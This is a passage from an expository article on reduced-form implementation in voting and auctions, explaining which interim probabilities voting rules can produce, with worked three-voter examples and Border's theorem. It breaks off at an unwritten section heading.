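# Reduced-form implementation in voting: which interim probabilities a voting rule can produce

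## Types, voting rules and the probabilities a voter faces

Reduced-form implementation is a problem in mechanism design, the branch of economic theory that studies rules for groups whose members hold private information. A voting rule fixes an outcome for every combination of votes. A single voter, who knows only their own preference, cannot tell which combination will arise, and so faces a probability for each alternative. The problem is to determine whether any voting rule generates a given list of these probabilities, covering every voter and every preference that voter might have.

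Economists ask which interim probabilities a voting rule can produce because the list of these probabilities is much shorter than a description of the rule. Gopalan, Nisan and Roughgarden (2018), in *Public Projects, Boolean Functions, and the Borders of Border's Theorem*, point out that the description of a rule grows exponentially with the number of participants, even when each has only two possible preferences and there are only two outcomes. But the goals and constraints of a design problem typically depend only on the interim probabilities, and the number of those grows in proportion to the number of participants. With thirty voters, two possible preferences each and two outcomes, a rule has to cover more than a billion combinations of preferences, while the list has sixty entries. To work with the list instead of the rule, a designer has to know which lists a rule can produce.

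### Types and the prior

A voter's **type** is what they privately know about their own preference. With two alternatives, a and b, and no voter indifferent between them, there are two types. An a-type prefers a and a b-type prefers b. *Symmetric reduced-form voting* (Lang and Mishra, 2024) uses this model, as do most of the examples below.

A type can describe more than a ranking. Gopalan and colleagues study a public project, such as a bridge, that each person values at either zero or a publicly known amount, and only that person knows which. In Lang's (2022) *Reduced-Form Allocations with Complementarity*, a type can represent a bargainer's attitude to risk or how much they value a compromise.

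A type profile lists one type for each voter. If two voters can each be type a or b, the possible profiles are aa, ab, ba and bb. The **prior** is the probability distribution over profiles, and everyone knows it. Types can be independent under the prior, so that a voter's own type is no evidence about anyone else's, or correlated, as one would expect if the same news had reached all the voters. Lang and Mishra allow correlation but require an exchangeable prior, under which a profile's probability depends only on how many voters have each type, so ab and ba are equally likely.

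### The rule and the three moments

A voting rule, also called an **ex post rule** and written q, gives the probability that each alternative wins at every profile. At each profile these probabilities add up to 1. Simple majority among three voters uses only the probabilities 0 and 1, but a rule for two voters that tosses a coin when they disagree gives each alternative probability 1/2 at the profiles ab and ba. With only two alternatives, q needs to record only the probability that a wins.

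The Latin tag refers to what people know. Economists distinguish three moments:

- *Ex ante*, nobody knows any type, including their own. Everyone has only the prior.
- At the *interim* moment each voter knows their own type and still has only probabilities for the types of the others.
- *Ex post*, the whole profile is in the open.

How one judges a rule can depend on when one evaluates it. Holmstrom and Myerson (1983), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, compared six concepts of efficiency, which differ in when they measure people's welfare and in whether they account for incentives. They also gave an example of a decision rule that is efficient by a concept that accounts for incentives, but that the people concerned might unanimously reject.

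Voters cast their votes at the interim moment. The **interim probability** Q_i(x | t_i) is the probability that alternative x wins, given that voter i has type t_i. In a formula:

Q_i(x | t_i) = Σ Pr(others' types | t_i) × q(x at the profile made up of t_i and the others' types)

The sum runs over every combination of types the other voters could have. Each term is the probability that q gives to x at that combination, multiplied by the probability that a voter of type t_i assigns to the combination. The result is an average over the other voters' types and any coin tosses in the rule, with voter i's own type held fixed. The **reduced form** of q is the list of these numbers for all voters and all types.

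### Majority rule with three voters

In an example with three voters, types are independent and each voter is equally likely to be an a-type or a b-type, so each of the eight type profiles has probability 1/8. Under simple majority, the alternative with at least two supporters wins.

| Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | a | a | a |
| a | a | b | a |
| a | b | a | a |
| a | b | b | b |
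| b | a | a | a |
| b | a | b | b |
| b | b | a | b |
| b | b | b | b |

If voter 1 is an a-type, only the top four rows remain possible, and each has probability 1/4. Alternative a wins in three of them, so Q_1(a | a-type) = 3/4. If voter 1 is a b-type, the bottom four rows remain and a wins in one, so Q_1(a | b-type) = 1/4. Voters 2 and 3 face the same probabilities because the rule treats all voters alike.

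An a-type loses only when both other voters are b-types, which has probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, so this also gives the 3/4.

When a rule and a prior treat all voters alike, two numbers describe the reduced form, usually written Q(a) and Q(b). Q(a) is the probability an a-type voter assigns to alternative a winning, and Q(b) is the probability a b-type voter assigns to the same outcome. Majority rule with three voters has the reduced form (3/4, 1/4). The probability that a wins is 1/2 ex ante and either 0 or 1 ex post.

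### What it means for a list to be implementable

A list of interim probabilities is **reduced-form implementable**, or achievable, if some ex post rule q produces every entry in the list under the given prior. The values of q must lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1 across the alternatives at every profile.

Some lists of interim probabilities are impossible to produce. Lang and Mishra observe that, with two or more voters, no rule can give a-types probability 1 of a winning and b-types probability 0. At a profile with voters of both types, a would have to win with probability 1 and also with probability 0.

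Other cases need some arithmetic. Gopalan and colleagues pose one as a puzzle about probabilities, and it translates directly into voting. Let two voters have independent types, each equally likely, and look for a rule under which a wins half the time overall and wins with probability 0.7 whenever a given voter is an a-type. Write q(aa), q(ab), q(ba) and q(bb) for the chance of a at the four profiles. Voter 1's requirement is that q(aa) and q(ab) average 0.7, so that they sum to 1.4. Voter 2's is that q(aa) and q(ba) sum to 1.4. The overall chance of one half means that all four numbers sum to 2. Add the equations for the two voters, subtract the last one, and what remains is

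q(aa) − q(bb) = 0.8.

The choice q(aa) = 0.8, q(ab) = q(ba) = 0.6, q(bb) = 0 satisfies everything, so the list is achievable.

If the target is 0.8 instead of 0.7, the same steps give q(aa) − q(bb) = 1.2. Two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so no rule produces this target. Adding voters does not help, because averaging over their types turns any larger rule into a two-voter rule with the same interim probabilities for the original pair. For a general target p the difference is 4p − 2, so p can be at most 3/4, which majority rule with three voters achieves. The next section maps the entire achievable set for three voters, which takes more work.

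The word "implementation" has an older and better-known meaning in economics. Implementation theory, which developed in the 1970s, studies how to design a game in which strategic people reach a desired outcome. The definition in *Implementation with Uncertain Evidence* (2022) is typical of the demanding versions. It requires the game to have an equilibrium in every state of the world and every equilibrium to lead to the prescribed outcome. Reduced-form implementability concerns only whether some voting rule can produce given interim probabilities, taking the types as given, and involves no game or equilibrium.

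A reduced form can be implementable even if strategic voters would not produce it under the given rule. Suppose three voters use minority rule, so that a wins when at most one of them is an a-type. The reduced form is (1/4, 3/4), the mirror image of the majority result, and it is implementable because a rule produces it. But an a-type who votes honestly under this rule lowers the chance that a wins. Strategic voters would therefore all vote for the alternative they dislike, and the outcome would be the same as under majority rule.

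### The prior is part of the question

The prior sets the weights in the average, so the same rule can have different reduced forms under different priors, and a list of probabilities can be achievable under one prior but not another. For example, two voters might have independent and equally likely types and use the rule "a wins only if both vote a". An a-type then gets a with probability 1/2, the chance that the other voter is also an a-type. A voter of the other type never gets a, so the reduced form is (1/2, 0).

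Now let the types be correlated, with probability 0.4 on aa, 0.4 on bb, and 0.1 on each of ab and ba. Each voter is still an a-type with probability 1/2, but given that one voter is an a-type, the other is now also an a-type with probability 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. The same rule has the reduced form (0.8, 0).

No rule produces (0.8, 0) under the independent prior. If b-types have zero chance of a, the rule must choose b at every profile that contains a b-type, so a can win only at aa. An a-type faces that profile half the time, so their chance of a is at most 1/2. "Achievable" therefore always means "achievable under the given prior".

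### One decision for everybody

A vote leads to a single decision that applies to everyone. In the lectures *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, Roughgarden (2018) expresses this for a public project, such as a town school, by requiring that all participants receive the same allocation at every profile. Economists first raised the reduced-form question for auctions, where, by contrast, if one bidder wins, the others lose.

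A restriction on interim probabilities follows, and any achievable list has to satisfy it. Take one voter's interim probabilities of a and average them, weighting each type by its probability. The result is the overall, ex ante chance that a wins, and that chance does not depend on whose point of view one started from. So for any two voters i and j,

Σ Pr(t_i) × Q_i(a | t_i) = Σ Pr(t_j) × Q_j(a | t_j),

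and the same holds for every other alternative. This is the **consistency condition**. Lang, who states it for two players with independent types, reads it as a requirement that both hold the same belief, ex ante, about the chance of each alternative. The argument does not need independence, because averaging conditional probabilities over a voter's types recovers the overall probability under any prior. In the correlated example each voter's numbers average to 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.4, the probability of the one profile at which a wins.

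When both types are equally likely, the condition rules out a list that gives voter 1 the numbers 3/4 and 1/4 but voter 2 the numbers 3/4 and 3/4, because a would win half the time by voter 1's numbers and three quarters of the time by voter 2's. The condition holds automatically when all voters share the same prior chances and the same interim probabilities. A list can satisfy the condition and still be unachievable, like the impossible target in the puzzle above, which gave each voter 0.8 as an a-type and 0.2 as a b-type, an average of one half.

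### Types, reports and honest voting

The discussion so far assumes that the rule acts on voters' true types. In practice it acts on the types they report, so a designer has to ask whether they would report honestly. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007), in its background paper for that year's economics prize, credits Leonid Hurwicz with introducing incentive compatibility in 1972. Two versions of it matter for voting.

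A rule is **Bayesian incentive compatible (BIC)** if every voter, whatever their type, does at least as well on average by reporting it truthfully as by reporting anything else when the others report truthfully. The average depends on the prior, so a rule can be BIC under one prior but not another.

A rule is **strategy-proof**, or dominant-strategy incentive compatible (DIC), if no voter gains by misreporting, whatever the others report. This requirement does not depend on the prior, so a strategy-proof rule is BIC under every prior.

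With two alternatives, both notions depend only on how likely each report makes a. Let an a-type value a at u(a) and b at the smaller number u(b). A report that brings a with probability p has expected utility u(b) + p × (u(a) − u(b)), which rises with p whatever the size of the gap between the utilities. An a-type therefore wants the report that makes a most likely, and a b-type wants the one that makes a least likely. Lang and Mishra use this to drop utilities from the problem. For the same reason, BIC coincides here with the ordinal version that Majumdar and Sen (2004) study in *Ordinally Bayesian Incentive Compatible Voting Rules*, which requires truth-telling to be best for every utility function that fits the voter's ranking.

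If types are independent, the reduced form is enough to check BIC. *Wherefore BIC = DIC?* (Whitmeyer, 2026) assumes independence, and its definition of BIC uses the same weights on the others' types whatever the voter's own type. An a-type who pretends to be a b-type then faces the same probability as a real b-type, Q(b). A rule for two alternatives that treats voters alike is BIC exactly when Q(a) is at least as large as Q(b). Majority rule is BIC because Q(a) is 3/4 and Q(b) is 1/4, but minority rule is not.

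This shortcut fails when types are correlated. In the earlier example of two voters with probabilities 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, under the rule where a wins only if both vote a, a truthful a-type gets a with probability 0.8. A b-type who reports a gets it with probability only 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2, because that is the probability a b-type assigns to the other voter being an a-type, and misreporting does not change it.

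The table gives the probability that a wins for each combination of true type and report, assuming the other voter reports honestly. It also includes a second rule, under which a wins exactly when the two votes differ.

| Rule | True type | Chance of a after reporting a | Chance of a after reporting b |
|---|---|---|---|
| a only if both vote a | a-type | 0.8 | 0 |
| a only if both vote a | b-type | 0.2 | 0 |
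| a only if the votes differ | a-type | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| a only if the votes differ | b-type | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The reduced form contains only the entries where report and type agree. For the second rule these are both 0.2, which would pass the test for independent types because Q(a) is not below Q(b). But the rule is not BIC, because an a-type who reports b raises the chance of a from 0.2 to 0.8. If types were independent and equally likely, every entry for that rule would be 1/2, so neither type could gain on average by misreporting and the rule would be BIC. It would still not be strategy-proof, because an a-type who knew that the other voter was voting a would want to vote b.

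Correlation destroys the incentive to be honest in that example, but it can also create one. Bhargava, Majumdar and Sen (2015), in *Incentive-compatible voting rules with positively correlated beliefs*, show this with two voters and three alternatives. Two types of voter 1 both rank a first and differ only in how they order b and c. Under the rule they consider, the two reports lead to a against different types of voter 2. Suppose each type cares almost exclusively about a. If both types hold the same beliefs about voter 2, they prefer the same report, so one of them will lie unless the two reports are equally likely to lead to a. A slight change in the beliefs upsets that equality. If beliefs depend on type, each type can think its honest report is more likely to lead to a, and the rule is then incentive compatible. Majumdar and Sen had found that, with independent beliefs and three or more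 alternatives, dictatorship is the only incentive-compatible rule that respects unanimous votes, outside special cases such as the uniform prior. With positively correlated beliefs, Bhargava and colleagues find that a much wider class of rules is incentive compatible.

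## Three voters: the whole achievable set, and why it stands in for the rule

When three voters have independent, equally likely types and the rule treats them alike, a plane figure shows every reduced form a rule can produce. Lang and Mishra use this case to illustrate their general theorem. Because the rule treats voters alike, it can depend only on how many are a-types, so four numbers describe it completely. These are q0, q1, q2 and q3, the probabilities that a wins when none, one, two or three of the voters are a-types. Majority rule sets q2 and q3 to 1 and the other two to 0.

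If the target gives every voter the same probabilities, a designer need only consider rules that treat all voters alike. If a rule that favours particular voters hits the target, the designer can assign the voters at random to the roles in that rule before applying it. The resulting rule treats everyone alike and has the same reduced form.

### From four numbers to two

Take an a-type voter. The other two voters include no a-type with probability 1/4, one with probability 1/2 and two with probability 1/4. Counting the voter in question, the total is therefore one, two or three a-types, and

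Q(a) = (q1 + 2q2 + q3)/4.

A b-type faces the same chances for the other two voters but adds nothing to the count, so

Q(b) = (q0 + 2q1 + q2)/4.

Plot Q(a) on the horizontal axis and Q(b) on the vertical. The rule that never chooses a sits at (0, 0). Raising one of the four numbers from 0 to 1 then moves the point by a fixed step:

- q3 moves it by (1/4, 0)
- q2 moves it by (1/2, 1/4)
- q1 moves it by (1/4, 1/2)
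- q0 moves it by (0, 1/4)

The lower right boundary comes from taking the steps in decreasing order of how much they add to Q(a) for each unit added to Q(b). The step for q3 comes first because it adds nothing to Q(b). The step for q2 adds two units to Q(a) for each unit added to Q(b), the step for q1 adds half a unit, and the step for q0 adds none. This order leads from (0, 0) through (1/4, 0), (3/4, 1/4) and (1, 3/4) to (1, 1). The opposite order gives the upper left boundary, which runs from (0, 0) through (0, 1/4), (1/4, 3/4) and (3/4, 1) to (1, 1). Every rule gives a point on one of these paths or between them.

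### The eight corners

Each corner comes from a rule that compares the number of a-types with a fixed quota. A **qualified majority with quota j** chooses a exactly when at least j voters are a-types. A **qualified anti-majority with quota j** chooses a exactly when fewer than j voters are a-types. Going round the figure from the origin, the corners are:

| (Q(a), Q(b)) | a wins when the number of a-types is | Rule |
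|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | never | anti-majority, quota 0: always b |
| (1/4, 0) | 3 | majority, quota 3: a needs everyone |
| (3/4, 1/4) | 2 or 3 | majority, quota 2: simple majority |
| (1, 3/4) | 1, 2 or 3 | majority, quota 1: one vote is enough |
| (1, 1) | anything | majority, quota 0: always a |
| (3/4, 1) | 0, 1 or 2 | anti-majority, quota 3 |
| (1/4, 3/4) | 0 or 1 | anti-majority, quota 2: minority rule |
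| (0, 1/4) | 0 | anti-majority, quota 1 |

These are the **extreme points** of the achievable set, meaning they are not mixtures of two other achievable points. The anti-majority rules, except the constant rule, give voters an incentive to lie, but as with minority rule in the previous section, this doesn't affect achievability.

The figure has eight sides and covers five eighths of the unit square. Four of the sides run along the edges of the square, where one of the probabilities is 0 or 1. The other four cut off the corners at the lower right and upper left:

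- 2Q(a) − Q(b) ≤ 5/4
- Q(a) − 2Q(b) ≤ 1/4
- 2Q(b) − Q(a) ≤ 5/4
- Q(b) − 2Q(a) ≤ 1/4

Each inequality follows from the formulas for Q(a) and Q(b). Substituting them into the left side of the first gives

2Q(a) − Q(b) = (3q2 + 2q3 − q0)/4.

The right side is largest, at 5/4, when q2 and q3 are 1 and q0 is 0. Because q1 does not appear in it, every rule with those values reaches the limit, whatever its q1. As q1 goes from 0 to 1, these rules fill the side of the achievable set between simple majority and the rule under which one vote is enough.

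The previous section found that no rule can give a-types a probability of 0.8 that a wins and b-types a probability of 0.2. This pair violates the inequality, since 2 × 0.8 − 0.2 is 1.4, which is more than 5/4. If the probability for a-types is 0.8, the probability for b-types must be at least 2 × 0.8 − 1.25 = 0.35. The rule that achieves (0.8, 0.35) chooses a whenever it has two or more supporters, and with probability 0.2 when it has one.

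### Many rules, one reduced form

Two rules are **reduced-form equivalent** if they produce the same interim probabilities. Equivalent rules are common because two equations cannot determine four unknowns. For example, adding the same amount to q1 and q3 and subtracting it from q0 and q2 changes neither Q(a) nor Q(b).

Suppose the rule chooses a if the number of a-votes is odd. For any voter, the other two cast an odd number of a-votes half the time, so a wins with probability 1/2 whatever the voter's own type. The reduced form is therefore (1/2, 1/2), the same as for a coin toss that ignores the votes. The reverse rule, which chooses a when the number of a-votes is even (including zero), also has this reduced form.

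Here is a less artificial pair of rules with the same reduced form. The first picks one of the three voters at random and follows that voter's wish. An a-type is picked with probability 1/3 and then gets a for certain. Otherwise someone else is picked, who is an a-type with probability 1/2, so Q(a) = 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. A b-type gets a only if someone else is picked and that person is an a-type, so Q(b) = 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. The second rule uses majority rule with probability 2/3 and tosses a coin with probability 1/3. Its reduced form is 2/3 × (3/4, 1/4) + 1/3 × (1/2, 1/2), which is also (2/3, 1/3).

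| Rule | q0 | q1 | q2 | q3 | (Q(a), Q(b)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a if the number of a-votes is odd | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | (1/2, 1/2) |
| Coin toss | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | (1/2, 1/2) |
| A random voter decides | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | (2/3, 1/3) |
| Majority (2/3) or coin toss (1/3) | 1/6 | 1/6 | 5/6 | 5/6 | (2/3, 1/3) |

The last two rules choose a with different probabilities at every count of votes. If all three voters want a, the random-voter rule always chooses it, while the mixture of majority and coin toss fails to do so one time in six.

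Only one rule produces each corner. At the simple majority corner, for example, the first two of the four inequalities hold with equality. The first equality forces q2 = q3 = 1 and q0 = 0, and the second forces q1 = 0, which leaves only majority rule. Any other point in the figure is a mixture of corners, so a designer can reach it by choosing at random among the eight rules in the table of corners, with suitable probabilities, before counting the votes. Lang and Mishra prove that quota rules produce the corners for any number of voters.

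### Why designers work with the set

A voter who knows only their own type judges a rule by that type's expected utility, which depends on the rule only through Q(a) or Q(b). Two reduced-form equivalent rules therefore give every type the same expected utility, and anything a designer computes from those utilities is also the same. Under independent types, the incentive constraint also depends only on Q(a) and Q(b), so equivalent rules either all satisfy it or all violate it. In the figure, the BIC rules are those on or below the diagonal.

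A designer can therefore optimise over the interim probabilities first and then find a rule that produces them. *Optimal Procurement Design* (2025), on how a buyer should choose among competing sellers, first solves for the best interim probabilities and then looks for a trading mechanism consistent with them. The paper justifies this order by noting that a seller's report affects their incentives only through the interim probability it brings.

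Describing a voting rule by its interim probabilities reduces the number of unknowns from four to two for three voters whom the rule treats alike, and from 2^n to 2n for n voters whom it may treat differently.

For some goals the shorter list is only a convenience. One such goal is to maximize the probability that a voter gets the alternative they prefer. Since each type is equally likely, this probability is Q(a)/2 + (1 − Q(b))/2, or 1/2 + (Q(a) − Q(b))/2. Adding the first two of the four inequalities and dividing by 3 gives Q(a) − Q(b) ≤ 1/2, so the probability cannot exceed 3/4, which majority rule achieves. One could find the same answer without the figure by choosing, at each profile, the alternative that more voters prefer.

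That method fails when a constraint or an objective ties the profiles together. Suppose a group wants to give a-types the best possible chance of a, but has promised that b-types will get b with probability at least 0.65. The promise concerns an average over profiles, so it can't be checked one profile at a time. It means Q(b) ≤ 0.35, and the inequality 2Q(a) − Q(b) ≤ 5/4 then gives Q(a) ≤ 0.8. The solution is the point (0.8, 0.35) in the figure, which is produced by the rule found above.

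Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2013), in *Generalized Reduced-Form Auctions*, describe the same difficulty in auctions where bidders can pay only up to a limit. Incentive compatibility ties a bidder's payment to their interim probabilities of winning, so a designer can check the limit against those probabilities but not against the outcome at a single profile. Andreyanov, Krasikov and Suzdaltsev (2026), in *Reduced Forms*, study sellers whose objectives are not linear in the interim probabilities, for instance because bidders can invest before the sale to raise the value of the good to them. The revenue from one type then depends on that type's overall probability of winning, so here too the seller cannot choose the best outcome one profile at a time.

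The achievable set is also convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its points. The rules form a convex set, a four-dimensional cube in which each of q0 to q3 runs from 0 to 1. The formulas for Q(a) and Q(b) are linear, so they carry mixtures of rules to mixtures of points, and the image of the cube is therefore convex as well. The cube's sixteen corners are the rules that never randomise. Eight of them map to the corners of the achievable set and the other eight to points inside it, two of these to the same point, (1/2, 1/2).

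Because the achievable set is convex, a linear objective always reaches its maximum at a corner, though other points may tie. Andreyanov and colleagues note that the same holds for a convex objective, one whose value at a mixture of points is never above the average of its values at those points. With three voters, a designer with such an objective need only compare the eight corners. An objective that rewards balance between the types can have its best point along a side or in the interior.

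This helps only if the chosen probabilities lie in the achievable set. In the example above, a group that ignored the limit might choose Q(a) = 1 and Q(b) = 0.35, which no rule can produce. For this reason, *Allocating Resources under Strategic Misrepresentation* (2026) begins the proof of its first theorem by considering only interim rules that some ex post rule generates. Gopalan and colleagues identify this requirement as the only obstacle to replacing the long description of a mechanism with the short one.

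### What the probabilities leave out

A reduced form does not fix the outcome at any particular profile, unless it happens to lie at a corner or on the boundary. It also leaves open whether the voters are pleased together or separately. The odd-number rule, the even-number rule and the coin toss all give each voter an even chance of getting their way, so the expected number of satisfied voters is 1.5 under each. The number itself behaves quite differently:

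| Rule | Nobody satisfied | One | Two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a if the number of a-votes is odd | 0 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| a if the number of a-votes is even | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 | 0 |
| Coin toss | 1/8 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 |

The odd-number rule follows the voters when they agree and overrules the majority when they split. The even-number rule does the opposite, so it satisfies at least two voters three times in four. A designer who wants to avoid outcomes that nobody likes, or who cares how satisfaction is spread within the group, needs more than Q(a) and Q(b). A later section requires rules to respect unanimous votes, and of these two only the odd-number rule does.

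The reduced form also doesn't determine whether a rule is strategy-proof. The odd-number rule is BIC because Q(a) equals Q(b), but it isn't strategy-proof, since an a-type who knew that exactly one other voter was voting a would want to vote b. The coin toss has the same reduced form and is strategy-proof, because no vote affects it.

In this instance a designer who needs strategy-proofness can swap one rule for the other without making any type worse off. Gershkov, Goeree and colleagues (2013) prove that such a swap is possible much more widely. When utilities are linear and each person's type is a single number, independent of the others, every BIC mechanism has a strategy-proof counterpart that gives all agents the same interim expected utilities and produces the same expected total surplus. Whitmeyer finds that, with independent types, the replacement always exists if there are at most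 two types or at most two prizes, but may not exist with three of each. These mechanisms may use payments, which the coin toss does not need.

### A test for any list of probabilities

The achievable set for three voters can be drawn. With more alternatives, or if the rule may treat voters differently, the set has too many dimensions to draw, so we need a test that doesn't rely on a picture.

The test uses weights. For every voter i, type t_i and alternative x, choose a number W_i(x | t_i), which may be positive, negative or zero. One can think of it as the points that x earns if voter i turns out to have type t_i. Now add up the interim probabilities, each multiplied by its weight and by the probability of the type:

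Σ Pr(t_i) × W_i(x | t_i) × Q_i(x | t_i),

where the sum runs over all voters, types and alternatives. Suppose that some rule q produces these interim probabilities. Each Q_i(x | t_i) is then an average of q over the types of the others, and Pr(t_i) times the probability of the others' types given t_i is the probability of the whole profile. The weighted sum is therefore the expected number of points held by the winning alternative.

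This gives an upper limit. At any profile, the alternatives have certain point totals, and the rule can do no better than choose the one with the highest total. If it randomises, it gets an average of the totals, which cannot exceed the largest. So no rule can push the weighted sum above

E[max over alternatives x of Σ W_i(x | t_i)],

where the inner sum runs over the voters and the expectation over type profiles. The rule that always picks the alternative with the most points reaches this limit. As a function of the weights, the limit is the **support function** of the achievable set.

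A list of interim probabilities is achievable if and only if, for every choice of weights, its weighted sum is at most the support function. Every achievable list passes this test because the support function is the largest weighted sum among achievable lists. For the converse, suppose that a list Q is not achievable. The achievable set is convex, and it is closed because it is the linear image of a closed and bounded set of rules. By the separating hyperplane theorem, a flat surface (a straight line in two dimensions) therefore separates Q from the set. This surface corresponds to a choice of weights for which the weighted sum at Q is larger than at any achievable point, and hence larger than the support function, so Q fails the test.

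Goeree and Kushnir (2022), in *A Geometric Approach to Mechanism Design*, derive this test for social choice problems in general and note that it still holds when types are correlated. They compare it with the theory of the firm. A firm's profit function, which gives the highest profit at each set of prices, is enough to recover everything the firm can produce. Here the weights correspond to prices, and the achievable set corresponds to what the firm can produce. In an earlier version, Goeree and Kushnir (2013) illustrate the idea with a triangle, finding the furthest point in each direction and then rebuilding the triangle from the resulting inequalities. Goeree and Kushnir (2016), in *Reduced form implementation for environments with value interdependencies*, extend the approach to cases where one person's value for an outcome depends on what others know.

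In the three-voter example it is enough to give points to alternative a only, with the same scale for every voter. Let a earn w points from each a-type and v points from each b-type, while b always has zero. The test becomes

(3/2) × (w Q(a) + v Q(b)) ≤ E[max(0, k w + (3 − k) v)],

with k the number of a-types. Setting w = 2 and v = −1 gives a totals of −3, 0, 3 and 6 points for k from 0 to 3. The probabilities of these counts are 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8, so the right side is 9/8 + 6/8 = 15/8. Multiplying both sides by 2/3 turns the test into 2Q(a) − Q(b) ≤ 5/4, the inequality that (0.8, 0.2) breaks.

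The support function also identifies the best rule for given weights. Suppose that a has a positive total when two or three voters are a-types and a negative total otherwise. Then the right side is (9w + 3v)/8, and multiplying by 2/3 gives a limit of (3/4)w + (1/4)v on w Q(a) + v Q(b). These coefficients are the interim probabilities under majority rule, the best rule for these weights. The corresponding result for firms is Hotelling's lemma, which states that the rate at which a firm's maximum profit changes with the price of its product equals the amount it should produce.

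The test involves infinitely many weights, but for three voters it is enough to check eight directions. The support function changes its formula only where a's total is zero for some k, because the best choice at that count switches there from one alternative to the other. This happens when (w, v) points along (1, 0), (0, 1), (2, −1), (1, −2) or the negative of one of these. Between two neighbouring directions the formula is linear, so the inequality for any weights there is a sum of positive multiples of the inequalities at the two ends. The eight directions correspond to the eight sides of the figure.

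With finitely many voters, types and alternatives, checking finitely many weights is enough, but we cannot tell which ones from the support function alone. Lang and Mishra note that, in their voting problem, the general expression gives neither the corners nor the specific inequalities a designer would need. In each case below, the question is therefore which weights to check. For voters whom the rule treats alike, a short list is enough however many voters there are. For a public project in which people have different stakes, Gopalan and colleagues show that no comparably usable list exists under standard assumptions in complexity theory.

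## One object and several bidders: where the question was first asked

When a seller has one object and several bidders want it, checking weights of 0 and 1 is enough to determine which interim probabilities are achievable. This result, known as Border's theorem, came out of research on auctions with risk-averse buyers.

### Buyers who dislike risk

A seller has little need to know the achievable set if buyers are risk neutral, meaning that they care only about their average gain. If their types are also independent, expected revenue is a weighted sum of winning probabilities, with weights that Roger Myerson derived in 1981. In regular cases, the seller maximizes expected revenue by giving the object, at each type profile, to the buyer with the highest positive weight.

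Maskin and Riley (1984), in *Optimal Auctions with Risk Averse Buyers*, studied auctions with risk-averse buyers. Such buyers will pay to avoid uncertainty, so the seller can profit by insuring them. But risk also helps the seller distinguish buyers who are eager for the object from those who are reluctant. The seller can discourage eager buyers from bidding low by attaching a risk to low bids that they would find harder to bear. Revenue from reluctant buyers falls, but the higher bids from eager buyers more than make up for it. Under the paper's conditions on preferences, the best auction fully insures the most eager type. Among buyers who lose, very eager ones receive a subsidy, and sufficiently reluctant ones may have to pay a penalty.

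In such an auction, buyers and seller care only about each type's probability of winning, payment after a win and payment after a loss. Because the buyers' utility is not linear in money, revenue is no longer a weighted sum of winning probabilities. The seller therefore has to choose Q, the winning probability as a function of type, all at once, and know which functions Q are achievable.

Maskin and Riley found a condition for auctions that treat all buyers alike, where buyers' types are drawn independently from the same distribution. For any cutoff, the chance that a given buyer has a type above the cutoff and wins cannot exceed the chance that the buyer's type is above the cutoff and is the highest of all. Every achievable Q satisfies this condition, and Maskin and Riley proved that it is also sufficient if higher types never win less often than lower ones. Their original proof covered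 only step functions, and Steven Matthews supplied the limiting argument that removed the restriction.

In the same issue of *Econometrica*, Matthews's *On the Implementability of Reduced Form Auctions* (1984) proposed a condition that uses arbitrary sets of types instead of only those above a cutoff, and conjectured that it is sufficient for any Q. Border's *Implementation of Reduced Form Auctions* (1991) proved the conjecture.

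### The theorem

Any number of bidders compete for one object, and each has finitely many possible types. At every type profile, the auction gives each bidder a probability of getting the object. These probabilities add up to at most 1, and the seller keeps the object with the remaining probability. Q_i(t_i) denotes the probability that bidder i wins, given type t_i.

Now choose a set of types for each bidder, possibly empty, and call them the distinguished types. A list of winning probabilities is achievable if and only if, for every such choice,

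Σ Pr(t_i) × Q_i(t_i) ≤ Pr(at least one bidder has a distinguished type),

where the sum runs over all bidders and their distinguished types. With independent types, the right side is 1 minus the product, over the bidders, of each one's chance of not having a distinguished type.

Every achievable list satisfies these inequalities. Pr(t_i) × Q_i(t_i) is the probability that bidder i has type t_i and wins. Only one bidder can win, so these events are mutually exclusive and the left side is the probability that the winner has a distinguished type. This is at most the probability that some bidder has a distinguished type, which is the right side.

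Border's 1991 theorem covers auctions that treat all bidders alike. *Reduced form auctions revisited* (Border 2007) extends it to auctions that may favour particular bidders. The proofs are simpler, but they assume finitely many types.

### Two bidders, high or low

Let two bidders have independent types, each high (H) or low (L) with probability 1/2, and let the auction treat them alike. Two numbers, Q(H) and Q(L), then describe the reduced form. Distinguishing the high type of both bidders gives

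Q(H) ≤ 3/4,

because 3/4 is the chance that at least one bidder is high. Distinguishing the low types gives Q(L) ≤ 3/4 in the same way, and distinguishing all types gives

Q(H) + Q(L) ≤ 1.

There are sixteen ways to choose the distinguished types here, but the other inequalities follow from these three. The achievable set has five corners:

| (Q(H), Q(L)) | Rule, with a coin toss between equal bidders |
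|---|---|
| (0, 0) | keep the object |
| (3/4, 0) | sell only to a high bidder |
| (3/4, 1/4) | sell to a high bidder if there is one, otherwise to a low bidder |
| (1/4, 3/4) | sell to a low bidder if there is one, otherwise to a high bidder |
| (0, 3/4) | sell only to a low bidder |

The pair (0.75, 0.25) is therefore achievable. The pair (0.8, 0.1) is not, even though it would leave the object unsold one time in ten. A high bidder would have to win with probability 0.8, but a high bidder is present with probability only 0.75.

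The same inequalities test an auction that treats bidders differently. Roughgarden (2017), in *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, gives an example with this prior. Bidder 1 would win with probability 7/8 as a high type and 1/4 as a low type, and bidder 2 with probabilities 3/4 and 1/8. The object would go to someone with probability exactly 1, but the winner would be a high type with probability (7/8 + 3/4)/2 = 13/16, which exceeds the 3/4 probability that at least one bidder is high. The probabilities become achievable if bidder 1's low type and bidder 2's high type each win with probability 1/2 instead. One rule that achieves them gives the object to bidder 1 when the two types are equal and to bidder 2 when only bidder 2 is high. When only bidder 1 is high, bidder 1 gets it with probability 3/4 and bidder 2 with probability 1/4.

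### Why the inequalities are sufficient

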